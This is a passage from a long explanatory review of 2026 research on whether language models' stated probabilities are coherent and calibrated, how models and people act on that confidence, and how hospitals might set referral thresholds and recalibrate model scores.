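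*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) measured the effect of separate prompts by asking models about a conjunction and its less likely part, both in the same prompt and in separate ones. In four configurations of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the conjunction's average probability was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher relative to its part's when the prompts were separate. These averages don't show how often the models rated a conjunction as more likely than its part. Even with separate prompts, Sonnet's average probability for the conjunction was lower than for its part.

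The negation test also works for probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2026 comparison of 19 models, matched such words to numbers on a scale of 100. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

### Three ways to get a probability

A language model has no single probability for an answer. Researchers use three kinds of output, which can disagree:

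- Verbalized confidence is a probability or confidence level that the model states in its text.
- A token probability comes from inside the model, which computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.
- A sampling frequency is the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer.

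In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. Each of 160 items had three mutually exclusive labels. In most items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

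| Output | Average distance of the total from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated in text | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

By its token probabilities, Qwen often rejects both a statement and its negation, whereas by its stated confidence it more often accepts both. Its stated confidence is either 0.05 or 0.95 in 70% of cases. When a model mostly uses these two values, its confidences in a statement and its negation usually add up to exactly 1, but one mistaken answer can raise the total to 1.9. That would explain why the gaps from 1 in Qwen's stated confidence are rarer but larger than Jev's.

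Jev and Qwen largely agreed on which labels were likely, with a correlation of 0.87 between their probabilities. Their negation gaps correlated at only 0.18, so the two systems broke the rule on different items. Jev's average gap fell from 0.142 on its least confident answers to 0.018 on its most confident ones. Qwen's gaps were 0.296, 0.333 and 0.272 at low, medium and high confidence. A user who relied only on confident answers would avoid most of Jev's incoherence but very little of Qwen's.

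All of these Qwen figures come from its token probabilities, so they do not establish that its stated confidence fails in the same places, or that it stays as incoherent when the model is confident. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and they note that larger models or reasoning modes may do better.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A gap between two answers may just be random variation. Zhu and Griffiths put each question to a model five times and found that the answers varied most when they were near the middle of the scale. A model whose answers vary between 0.45 and 0.55 will pass a strict negation test only some of the time. Averaging several answers would remove such gaps, but it would not help a model that gives 0.6 to both a statement and its negation every time.

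In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) designed a test to tell the two apart and applied it to seven frontier models. The test uses the law of total probability, with cases that the model has to infer from evidence in the prompt. In one item, about a textile plant that may close, the model sees the track records of three news sources and their current reports on the plant. Each source is either careful, and right 85% of the time, or careless, and right 55% of the time.

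It then answers five questions in separate prompts: how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each case. The correct answers satisfy

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measures gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that gave 0.40 directly but answered the other four questions correctly would have a gap of 0.41.

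Potash asked some items in three wordings. If the gaps for one item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, which suggests noise. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the inconsistency persists across wordings. The average of three gaps still contains a third of a single gap's noise variance, so Potash subtracts that amount before estimating the size of the persistent gaps.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
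|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The largest average gap among the models is about 4.5 times the smallest, and for the best two models it is less than 2 percentage points on the ordinary scale. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large violations, so it can exceed the average gap. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most items but far off on a few.

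Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging its answers over several wordings should help. Gemini's gaps tend to persist across wordings. Persistent incoherence is statistically clear for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though small for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates come from only 57 items and are very uncertain. Opus's estimate of 0.00, for instance, is compatible with a persistent gap of up to 0.14.

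The persistent gaps mostly varied in direction from item to item, so a fixed correction, such as lowering every direct answer by a few points, would remove little of the incoherence.

### Which questions cause trouble

By late 2026, the strongest models could easily pass simple checks, at least on questions with the evidence in the prompt. In Potash's study, each model's probabilities for the possible cases typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. When the records stated every probability and the item was a short calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055.

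The gaps grew when the evidence was in words, such as "almost always correct", and the claim combined several linked parts. On these items, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.110 when they had to diagnose which of three faults a pump had from equally vague descriptions, so vague words alone did not cause the larger gaps.

Longer reasoning did not make the models' stated probabilities more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in training, and the models ran at different effort settings. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. The wording that led to longer reasoning produced probabilities that were neither more nor less coherent.

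Some reasoning may still produce more coherent probabilities than none. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of LLaMA-3-8B, a small and much older model. The average gap between its confidence in two-step questions and the product of its confidences in the steps fell from 0.244 to 0.144. These confidences are sampling frequencies on an ordinary probability scale, so the gaps are not comparable with Potash's.

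### Incoherence as an alarm

In each of the seven models Potash tested, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus combined had only six gaps above 0.5.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because incoherence sets a minimum for the error. If the direct answer and the answer calculated from the cases differ by 0.6, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more. The mix of items may also contribute, because both errors and gaps were generally larger when the records used words instead of stating every probability. Direct answers were off by 0.69 on average on the verbal items and by 0.09 on the numerical ones. A user can see that a question is vague without testing for coherence.

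A large gap also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the answer calculated from the cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Always trusting the calculated answer would therefore have helped Gemini and harmed Haiku.

In one instance the gap exposed a specific mistake. The item listed 300 batteries from two production lines, and DeepSeek had to say what share would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose batteries did better under slow charging. DeepSeek's answers about each line were correct and together implied the right answer, 0.605.

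Incoherent confidence in rival answers can also be a sign that a model doesn't know the right one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that a model which knows nothing about a person might give 60% to "born in 1980" and 60% to "born in 1990", though both can't be right. They tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, with ten candidate answers for each, and added up its confidence in the candidates. The average total was higher for questions that the model got wrong. They measured confidence using token probabilities, which they count as a form of verbalized confidence.

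Wang and Stengel-Eskin then divided each confidence by the total and averaged the result with the answer's sampling frequency. On two sets of short questions, this lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 and 0.092 compared with the best rival method. The improvement comes from combining the two techniques, not just from correcting the incoherence.

Between models, the value of the alarm depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues calculated how strongly each check's violations correlated with forecasters' Brier scores, using questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. Six of the ten checks illustrate the range:

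| Check | Passed by answering 50% to everything? | Correlation, forecasting websites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" within its possible range | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |

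On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster who always answers 50% would fail have the strongest correlations of the ten. This is expected because a forecaster who knows little and stays near 50% should look inaccurate, and only those three checks penalize staying near 50%. The pattern is less clear on the website questions, where one of the three has a correlation of only 0.20.

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of these correlations. But error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check therefore seems to measure something beyond general ability, although the study covered a limited selection of forecasters.

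### Passing without knowing anything

A model that always answers 50% passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. Li and colleagues point out that a system could similarly pass their own test by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label. Its answers would be perfectly coherent but would contain no information about the item.

Excessive certainty can also produce a pass. Matta and colleagues divide the properties of a good confidence measure into three groups. Structural properties follow from the probability axioms, such as a total of 1 over rival answers. Faithfulness means that rewording a question or an answer doesn't change the confidence. Usefulness covers calibration and discrimination, which depend on what is true. Their main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and produced very different results for stated confidence and for the share of 16 attempts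 that gave the same answer:

| Measure | Stated in text | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the total over rival answers from 1 | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
| Gap between a two-step question and the product of its steps | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Two-step question gets more confidence than its last step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Change when the question is reworded | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.251 |
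| Discrimination (chance is 0.5, perfect is 1) | 0.559 | 0.825 |

The stated confidence does much better on the three middle rows because it is nearly always close to 1. If a model gives 1.0 to a question and to each of its steps, the product rule holds exactly, since 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0. The same high confidence causes the failure in the first row, where the model's stated confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about six because it was almost certain of each answer when asked about it. Its stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

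The sampling frequencies were more useful but failed more checks, which suggests that passing them is a poor guide to usefulness. But the 31% rate is a doubtful measure of incoherent belief because it depends on Matta and colleagues' stated assumption that the frequency of an answer equals the model's belief in it. With sixteen attempts, some failures could also be due to chance. If a model had a 60% chance of giving its main answer to both questions, the two-step question would get the higher frequency in about 43% of comparisons.

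The comparison can also record a violation when a model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose the two-step question is where a film's director was born. A model wrongly believes with probability 0.9 that Smith directed the film, and it knows that Smith was born in London, so it answers "London" in 90% of attempts. When the prompt names the real director, Jones, the model is unsure and answers "Leeds" in 50% of attempts. The check records a violation because 0.9 is more than 0.5, although the model's only fault is a mistake about the director. A correct answer to the whole question does require a correct last step, but the model's two answers may concern different people.

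Matta and colleagues argue that incoherent belief and unfaithful sampling each make the frequencies unfit for uses that need real probabilities. Their warning about the frequencies is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the model believes.

A model that passes one coherence test can still fail another. Li and colleagues cite a comparison by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. According to Jhang, the same comparison found that GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

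A model can pass every check even if all its probabilities are wrong. In the textile plant item, suppose a model misreads the Gazette's record and gives the Gazette a 0.5 chance of being careful. The cases then imply 0.5 × 0.114 + 0.5 × 0.374 = 0.244. If the model also answers 0.244 directly, its gap is zero, although the correct probability is 0.307. Among Potash's most coherent answers, the average error was still between 0.21 and 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model. On the verbal items, some of this error comes from how a model translates words like "usually" into numbers.

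### Correcting the answers

If incoherence caused much of the error, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model several related questions and replaced its forecasts with the coherent ones that a trader would use to secure the largest guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

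This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total penalty over a set of related forecasts. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its negation, and the event happens. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the total squared penalty from 0.10 to 0.08. But the penalty for the event's forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the user may have asked only about the event.

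Jhang had somewhat better results with three mutually exclusive options that covered every possibility. When four models rated each option in a separate prompt, dividing each rating by the sum of the three reduced the average error from 8.44 to 6.96 percentage points. Asking for all three ratings together and telling the model to make them add up to 100% gave an average error of 8.67 points after the same rescaling. Rescaling cannot change which option ranks first, so it would not help a user who picks the top one.

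Another approach is to ask for several estimates in one reply and average them, hoping the errors cancel. Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one number, and estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, when asked for five with weights. The five estimates are not independent, because the model conditions each one on those before it.

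In a later experiment, Jhang compared ways of asking the same four models for probabilities that follow from Bayes' theorem:

| Request | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points because it led the models to produce worse estimates. The weighting itself had little effect, since replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. On a different task, where the prompt described the same facts either as successes or as failures, combining several weighted estimates gave a lower average error than using a single estimate, but most of that improvement came from one model.

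## Acting on a language model's stated confidence

Coherence tests compare a model's probabilities with one another. When errors have serious consequences, a person or program must also compare a probability with a threshold and act on the result. The model might decline to answer, a person might check the answer, or a separate program might refer the case to a specialist. Each arrangement has been tested, and each can fail even when the stated confidence is informative.

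### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten language models under a scoring rule in which a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging up to 100. The prompt stated the penalty and asked for a confidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models had to work out this threshold themselves.

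On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models almost never abstained at any penalty, although most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The table shows six of the ten models. Scores are divided by 1 + λ and then averaged over penalties of 10 or more, so a score of −0.6 at a penalty of 100 means losing about 61 points per question. The last column shows the score each model would have had if a program had withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

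| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

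The rule raised the scores of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten still scored below 0, the score a program would get by never answering. The remaining loss comes from overconfidence, because at a penalty of 10 the rule accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 0.95, however often such answers are wrong.

A model can therefore act consistently with its stated confidence and still do a lot of damage. Qwen3-Next had the smallest regret of the ten models when judged by its own confidence (0.025), because it was so confident that answering often looked like the right choice. GPT-5-nano had the largest regret (0.368) but the best score under the outside rule, because its lower confidence led the rule to withhold nearly all its answers.

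The outside rule made less difference on graduate-level science questions, which the models answered much better. It improved scores on these questions by 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties. None of the ten models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer models may respond better to penalties.

### Models that do abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. When given that option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. Confidence here means the token probability of the chosen answer, recalibrated on other questions.

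They also changed the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They recorded its internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted the average difference between the two groups while the model worked on new questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered the signal and 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that something like confidence influences whether a model answers.

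Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model abstains more often when it is less confident, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it abstains more often when errors are penalized more heavily. A model can do the first without doing the second. The studies' prompts also differed. GPT-4o's prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the advice that "it's better to be safe than sorry". In a later test, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, so the model did not have to derive one from a penalty.

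The choice of models and prompts also favoured abstention. Kumaran and colleagues left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma rarely abstained under the original threshold prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. These steps make sense for studying how abstention works, but they make the results a poor guide to how often models abstain in ordinary use.

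GPT-4o's abstentions were also not very selective. When allowed to abstain, it gave 300 right and 134 wrong answers, compared with 637 and 363 when it had to answer every question. Under the scoring rule of Wang and colleagues, abstaining this often would improve its score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points. At a penalty of 10, it would reduce the loss from 2,993 points to 1,040, but answering nothing would lose no points. To do well, a model must abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong and adjust how often it abstains to the stakes.

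### Commitment and correctness

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, which answered questions and then rated their confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know".

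Kumaran measured how well the confidence ratings predicted both the later decision and the correctness of the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the ratings scored 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities did not predict either one reliably better than the other.

That gap alone does not prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model stands by every answer it rates above 70. Its ratings would then perfectly predict which answers it stands by, but only moderately predict which are correct.

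To separate the two explanations, Kumaran removed from each stated confidence the part that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. If stated confidence were just a noisier version of the same information, removing that part should have left only noise. The remainder predicted the later decision, with a median of 0.64 across eight comparisons, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities the part that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

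Part of a model's stated confidence predicts what the model will do but contains almost no information about whether its answer is true. This part could be a separate signal of commitment, or it could come from a shared error. For example, a familiar-looking name might make a wrong answer seem right both when the model rates its confidence and when it later decides whether to keep the answer.

Measurements of Gemma 4's internal activity support the same conclusion. The activity just after an answer predicted the model's later decision with a score of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only about 0.66. Pushing that activity in a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

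Stated confidence is some evidence of correctness. Every model in the study withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Token probabilities were available for only two of the four reasoning models. For those two, stated confidence identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of a final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. The results are compatible with the lack of abstention that Wang and colleagues found. A model that keeps 95% of its answers may still withhold the 5% with the lowest confidence, which gives a good prediction score even if the stakes call for withholding most of its answers.

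### People who see the number

A person who sees a model's uncertainty might act on it even when the model does not. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged eight answers from GPT-4o-mini to difficult medical questions, four of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

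| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |
| One overall score | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The reasoning diagram made people check less, possibly because it seemed to give them enough information to judge the answer. But its scores came from the same model that wrote the answers, so people who consulted it instead of another source had no independent check. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, and they accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

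The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays also looked different, and the word shading used token probabilities while the other two used stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method and display. The result is still evidence that showing uncertainty can reduce checking.

Professionals may make the opposite mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their minds. They switched in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right (139 of 1,384), and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and the advice was wrong. If advice has so little influence on specialists, adding a stated confidence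 may not change their decisions much.

There is little controlled evidence on this point. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* found only one experiment that directly measured trust, and it concerned remote decisions about strep throat. Average trust was 4.95 for a familiar clinical score, 4.65 for an AI display with performance figures, and 4.62 for one that showed which features mattered. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether either display helps people reject bad advice.

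### Average error and error at the threshold

Medical evaluations of language models usually report calibration as an average. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the gap was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Depending on its patients, a hospital could therefore get much worse calibration than the overall figure suggests. A figure for the hospital's own specialty would still be an average, so it would not show how reliable the model's confidence is at the threshold where the hospital refers patients.

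According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), using a model is better than treating nobody if the proportion of patients with the condition is above the treatment threshold among those the model marks for treatment. It is better than treating everybody if that proportion is below the threshold among the patients the model leaves out.

A triage study shows how little an average can reveal about this. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, tested whether models notice that they need more information before recommending care. Reference labels said that this was so at 37 of 135 points in the test cases. They asked Jev, the system that returns probabilities directly, in two ways and used a threshold of 0.5 for both:

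| Question to Jev | Brier score | Caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More information" as one of four possible actions | 0.203 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate question about whether the information is sufficient | 0.212 | 36 | 54 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, but the first version would miss nearly every case and the second would delay more than half of the patients who were ready for a recommendation. Giving every case the same probability, the frequency in an earlier set of cases, would score 0.199, slightly better than either version, without distinguishing one patient from another. General-purpose models that stated their probabilities in text also did poorly on the four-action question; the best caught 10 of the 37 and the worst caught none.

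*Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports how small open models that answer questions about medical images perform at particular confidence cut-offs. One model, MedGemma, originally gave high confidence to almost everything. A rule that sent answers below a cut-off to a clinician flagged 0.1% of cases and caught practically none of the errors. After the model was trained to improve its stated confidence, the same cut-off flagged 10.6% of cases and caught half of all errors, and 91.5% of the flagged cases were errors. The trained model's average calibration error was slightly higher than before, so a buyer who compared only that figure would have chosen the wrong version.

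The improvement carried over only partly to harder questions. On an expert-level exam, with a higher cut-off, the original model gave 76 wrong recommendations per 100 cases and the trained model gave 25. The number fell because the trained model made fewer recommendations overall. Its confidence on this exam was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A model can also miss fewer patients by using a more cautious threshold. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model was less likely than the specialists to rate the risk as low, both for patients who later developed the complication and for those who did not. The study attributes this difference to caution rather than a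 better ability to tell the two groups apart. The extra caution may be right for a serious, treatable complication, but specialists could be equally cautious by lowering their own threshold.

### Ten thousand patients and three round numbers

Stated confidence often takes only a few values. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested older models on children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 99.4% of the images the same confidence score, 90, and its ranking was close to chance. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which also tested older models, 88.4% of the worst errors came with high confidence.

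Bunching can cause trouble even when the ranking is good. Suppose 10,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have a rare, serious condition. A model answers "absent" for everyone, with a confidence of 95%, 90% or 70%:

| Stated confidence in "absent" | Patients | With the condition | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8,930 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 832 | 40 | 4.8% |
| 70% | 238 | 40 | 16.8% |

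The model looks good on three measures. It gives the right answer for 99% of patients. Its average calibration error is 0.05, lower than that of any model in the study by Boie and colleagues. If we pick one patient with the condition and one without it, the model is less confident about the sick patient 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

Now suppose that missing a case is 50 times as bad as making a referral, and that the specialist recognises every case. Referral is then worthwhile when the risk is above 2%.

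| Patients referred | Referrals | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Confidence below 90% | 238 | 60 | 3,238 |
| Confidence of 90% or below | 1,070 | 20 | 2,070 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A hospital that refers patients when the model's stated confidence is below 90% misses 60 of the 100 cases. Changing the rule to "90% or below" catches 40 of those, because the model states exactly 90% for 832 patients. A program that takes the numbers literally does worst of all. It reads 95% confidence as a 5% risk, which is above the 2% threshold for referral, so it refers everyone. An average calibration error of five percentage points is too large for a threshold that low.

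If the hospital wants to miss no more than 10 cases, it also has to refer everyone, because the last 20 patients with the condition have the same score as 8,910 healthy ones. A score that ranked patients equally well overall but had no ties could find 90 cases with about 4,000 referrals, assuming that scores in the sick and healthy groups follow normal curves of equal width.

### Four remedies

**Recalibration on local cases** replaces each stated confidence with the error rate the hospital has observed at that level. In the example, 95% confidence would become a risk of 0.2% and 90% would become 4.8%, and the program would then choose the cheapest policy in the table. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) offers some evidence from three models that predicted eight diseases using real patient data. Their original probabilities scored worse than giving every patient the average rate. Recalibration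 lowered the Brier score for all three models, which then did better than reviewing every patient at thresholds below, near and above the average disease rate.

Recalibration requires enough cases of the condition. In a random sample of 500 patients from the example, only five would have it on average, and there is a 13% chance that no patient with the condition would be in the 90% group. A simple recalibration would then set that group's risk to zero, and the program would stop referring those patients. Thresholds can also perform differently on new cases. When You and colleagues chose Jev's thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 10% in one set of cases, the false alarm rates in the test cases were 15% and 16%. Recalibration also leaves ties in place, so it cannot separate the 20 patients in the 95% group from the others with that score.

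Even after recalibration, the rule for referring cases must reflect how bad each kind of error is. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil et al., 2026) recalibrated language models' stated confidence about whether lung nodules were cancerous and sent uncertain cases to a specialist image model. The language model handled 76.5% of cases alone. But the rule treats a case as uncertain when its probability is near 0.5, which suits a task where false positives and false negatives are equally bad. It would count a nodule with a 5% chance of cancer as confidently benign and not refer it.

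**Repeating or rewording a question** can reveal unstable answers, but exact repetition may reveal very few. When You and colleagues repeated identical requests to Jev, one or two of its 135 decisions changed, depending on the form of the question. Rewording the request changed 15 or 17. A hospital could refer the patients whose results change with the wording, which might also separate some patients who share a score. It would still miss errors that occur under every wording, like the persistent gaps Potash measured.

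**Coherence correction** can break ties by also asking the model about rival answers. Suppose the model gives 95% to "absent" for two patients but, when asked separately, gives "present" 5% for one and 20% for the other. Dividing each 95% by that patient's total leaves the first at 95% and lowers the second to 83%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that this kind of correction helped with trivia questions. Before correction, 24% of the wrong answers had the top confidence, so any cut-off that accepted an answer also accepted those. The correction separated many of the tied answers. Combined with sampling, it was better calibrated with 10 calls to the model than sampling alone with 100.

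The correction doesn't help a sick patient who gets 95% for "absent" and 5% for "present", because those numbers are already coherent. It also doesn't ensure that a corrected 83% means a 17% risk, so the hospital would still need local cases to check this.

**An external rule that applies the costs** addresses the failure to abstain most directly, and it improved the score of every model that Wang and colleagues tested on the hard exam. The rule should also allow for mistakes by the reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review is worthwhile when

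chance of error > reviewer's error rate + (cost of review / loss from an error)

With the example's figures and a specialist who is never wrong, this gives the 2% threshold. If 3% of the specialist's conclusions were wrong, each with the same loss of 50, the threshold would rise to 5%, and referring the 90% group would no longer be worthwhile.

No such rule can catch errors that come with high confidence. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* simulated one that sent 235 of 1,000 predictions to human review. Of the reviewed predictions, 34.5% were wrong, compared with 18.4% of the rest, so the rule did better than random selection. But 141 of the 222 errors were among the 765 predictions that nobody reviewed. In the referral example, a specialist who checked 500 random patients from the 95% group would find about one of the 20 missed cases. Finding most of them at a reasonable cost would take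 another test or a better model.
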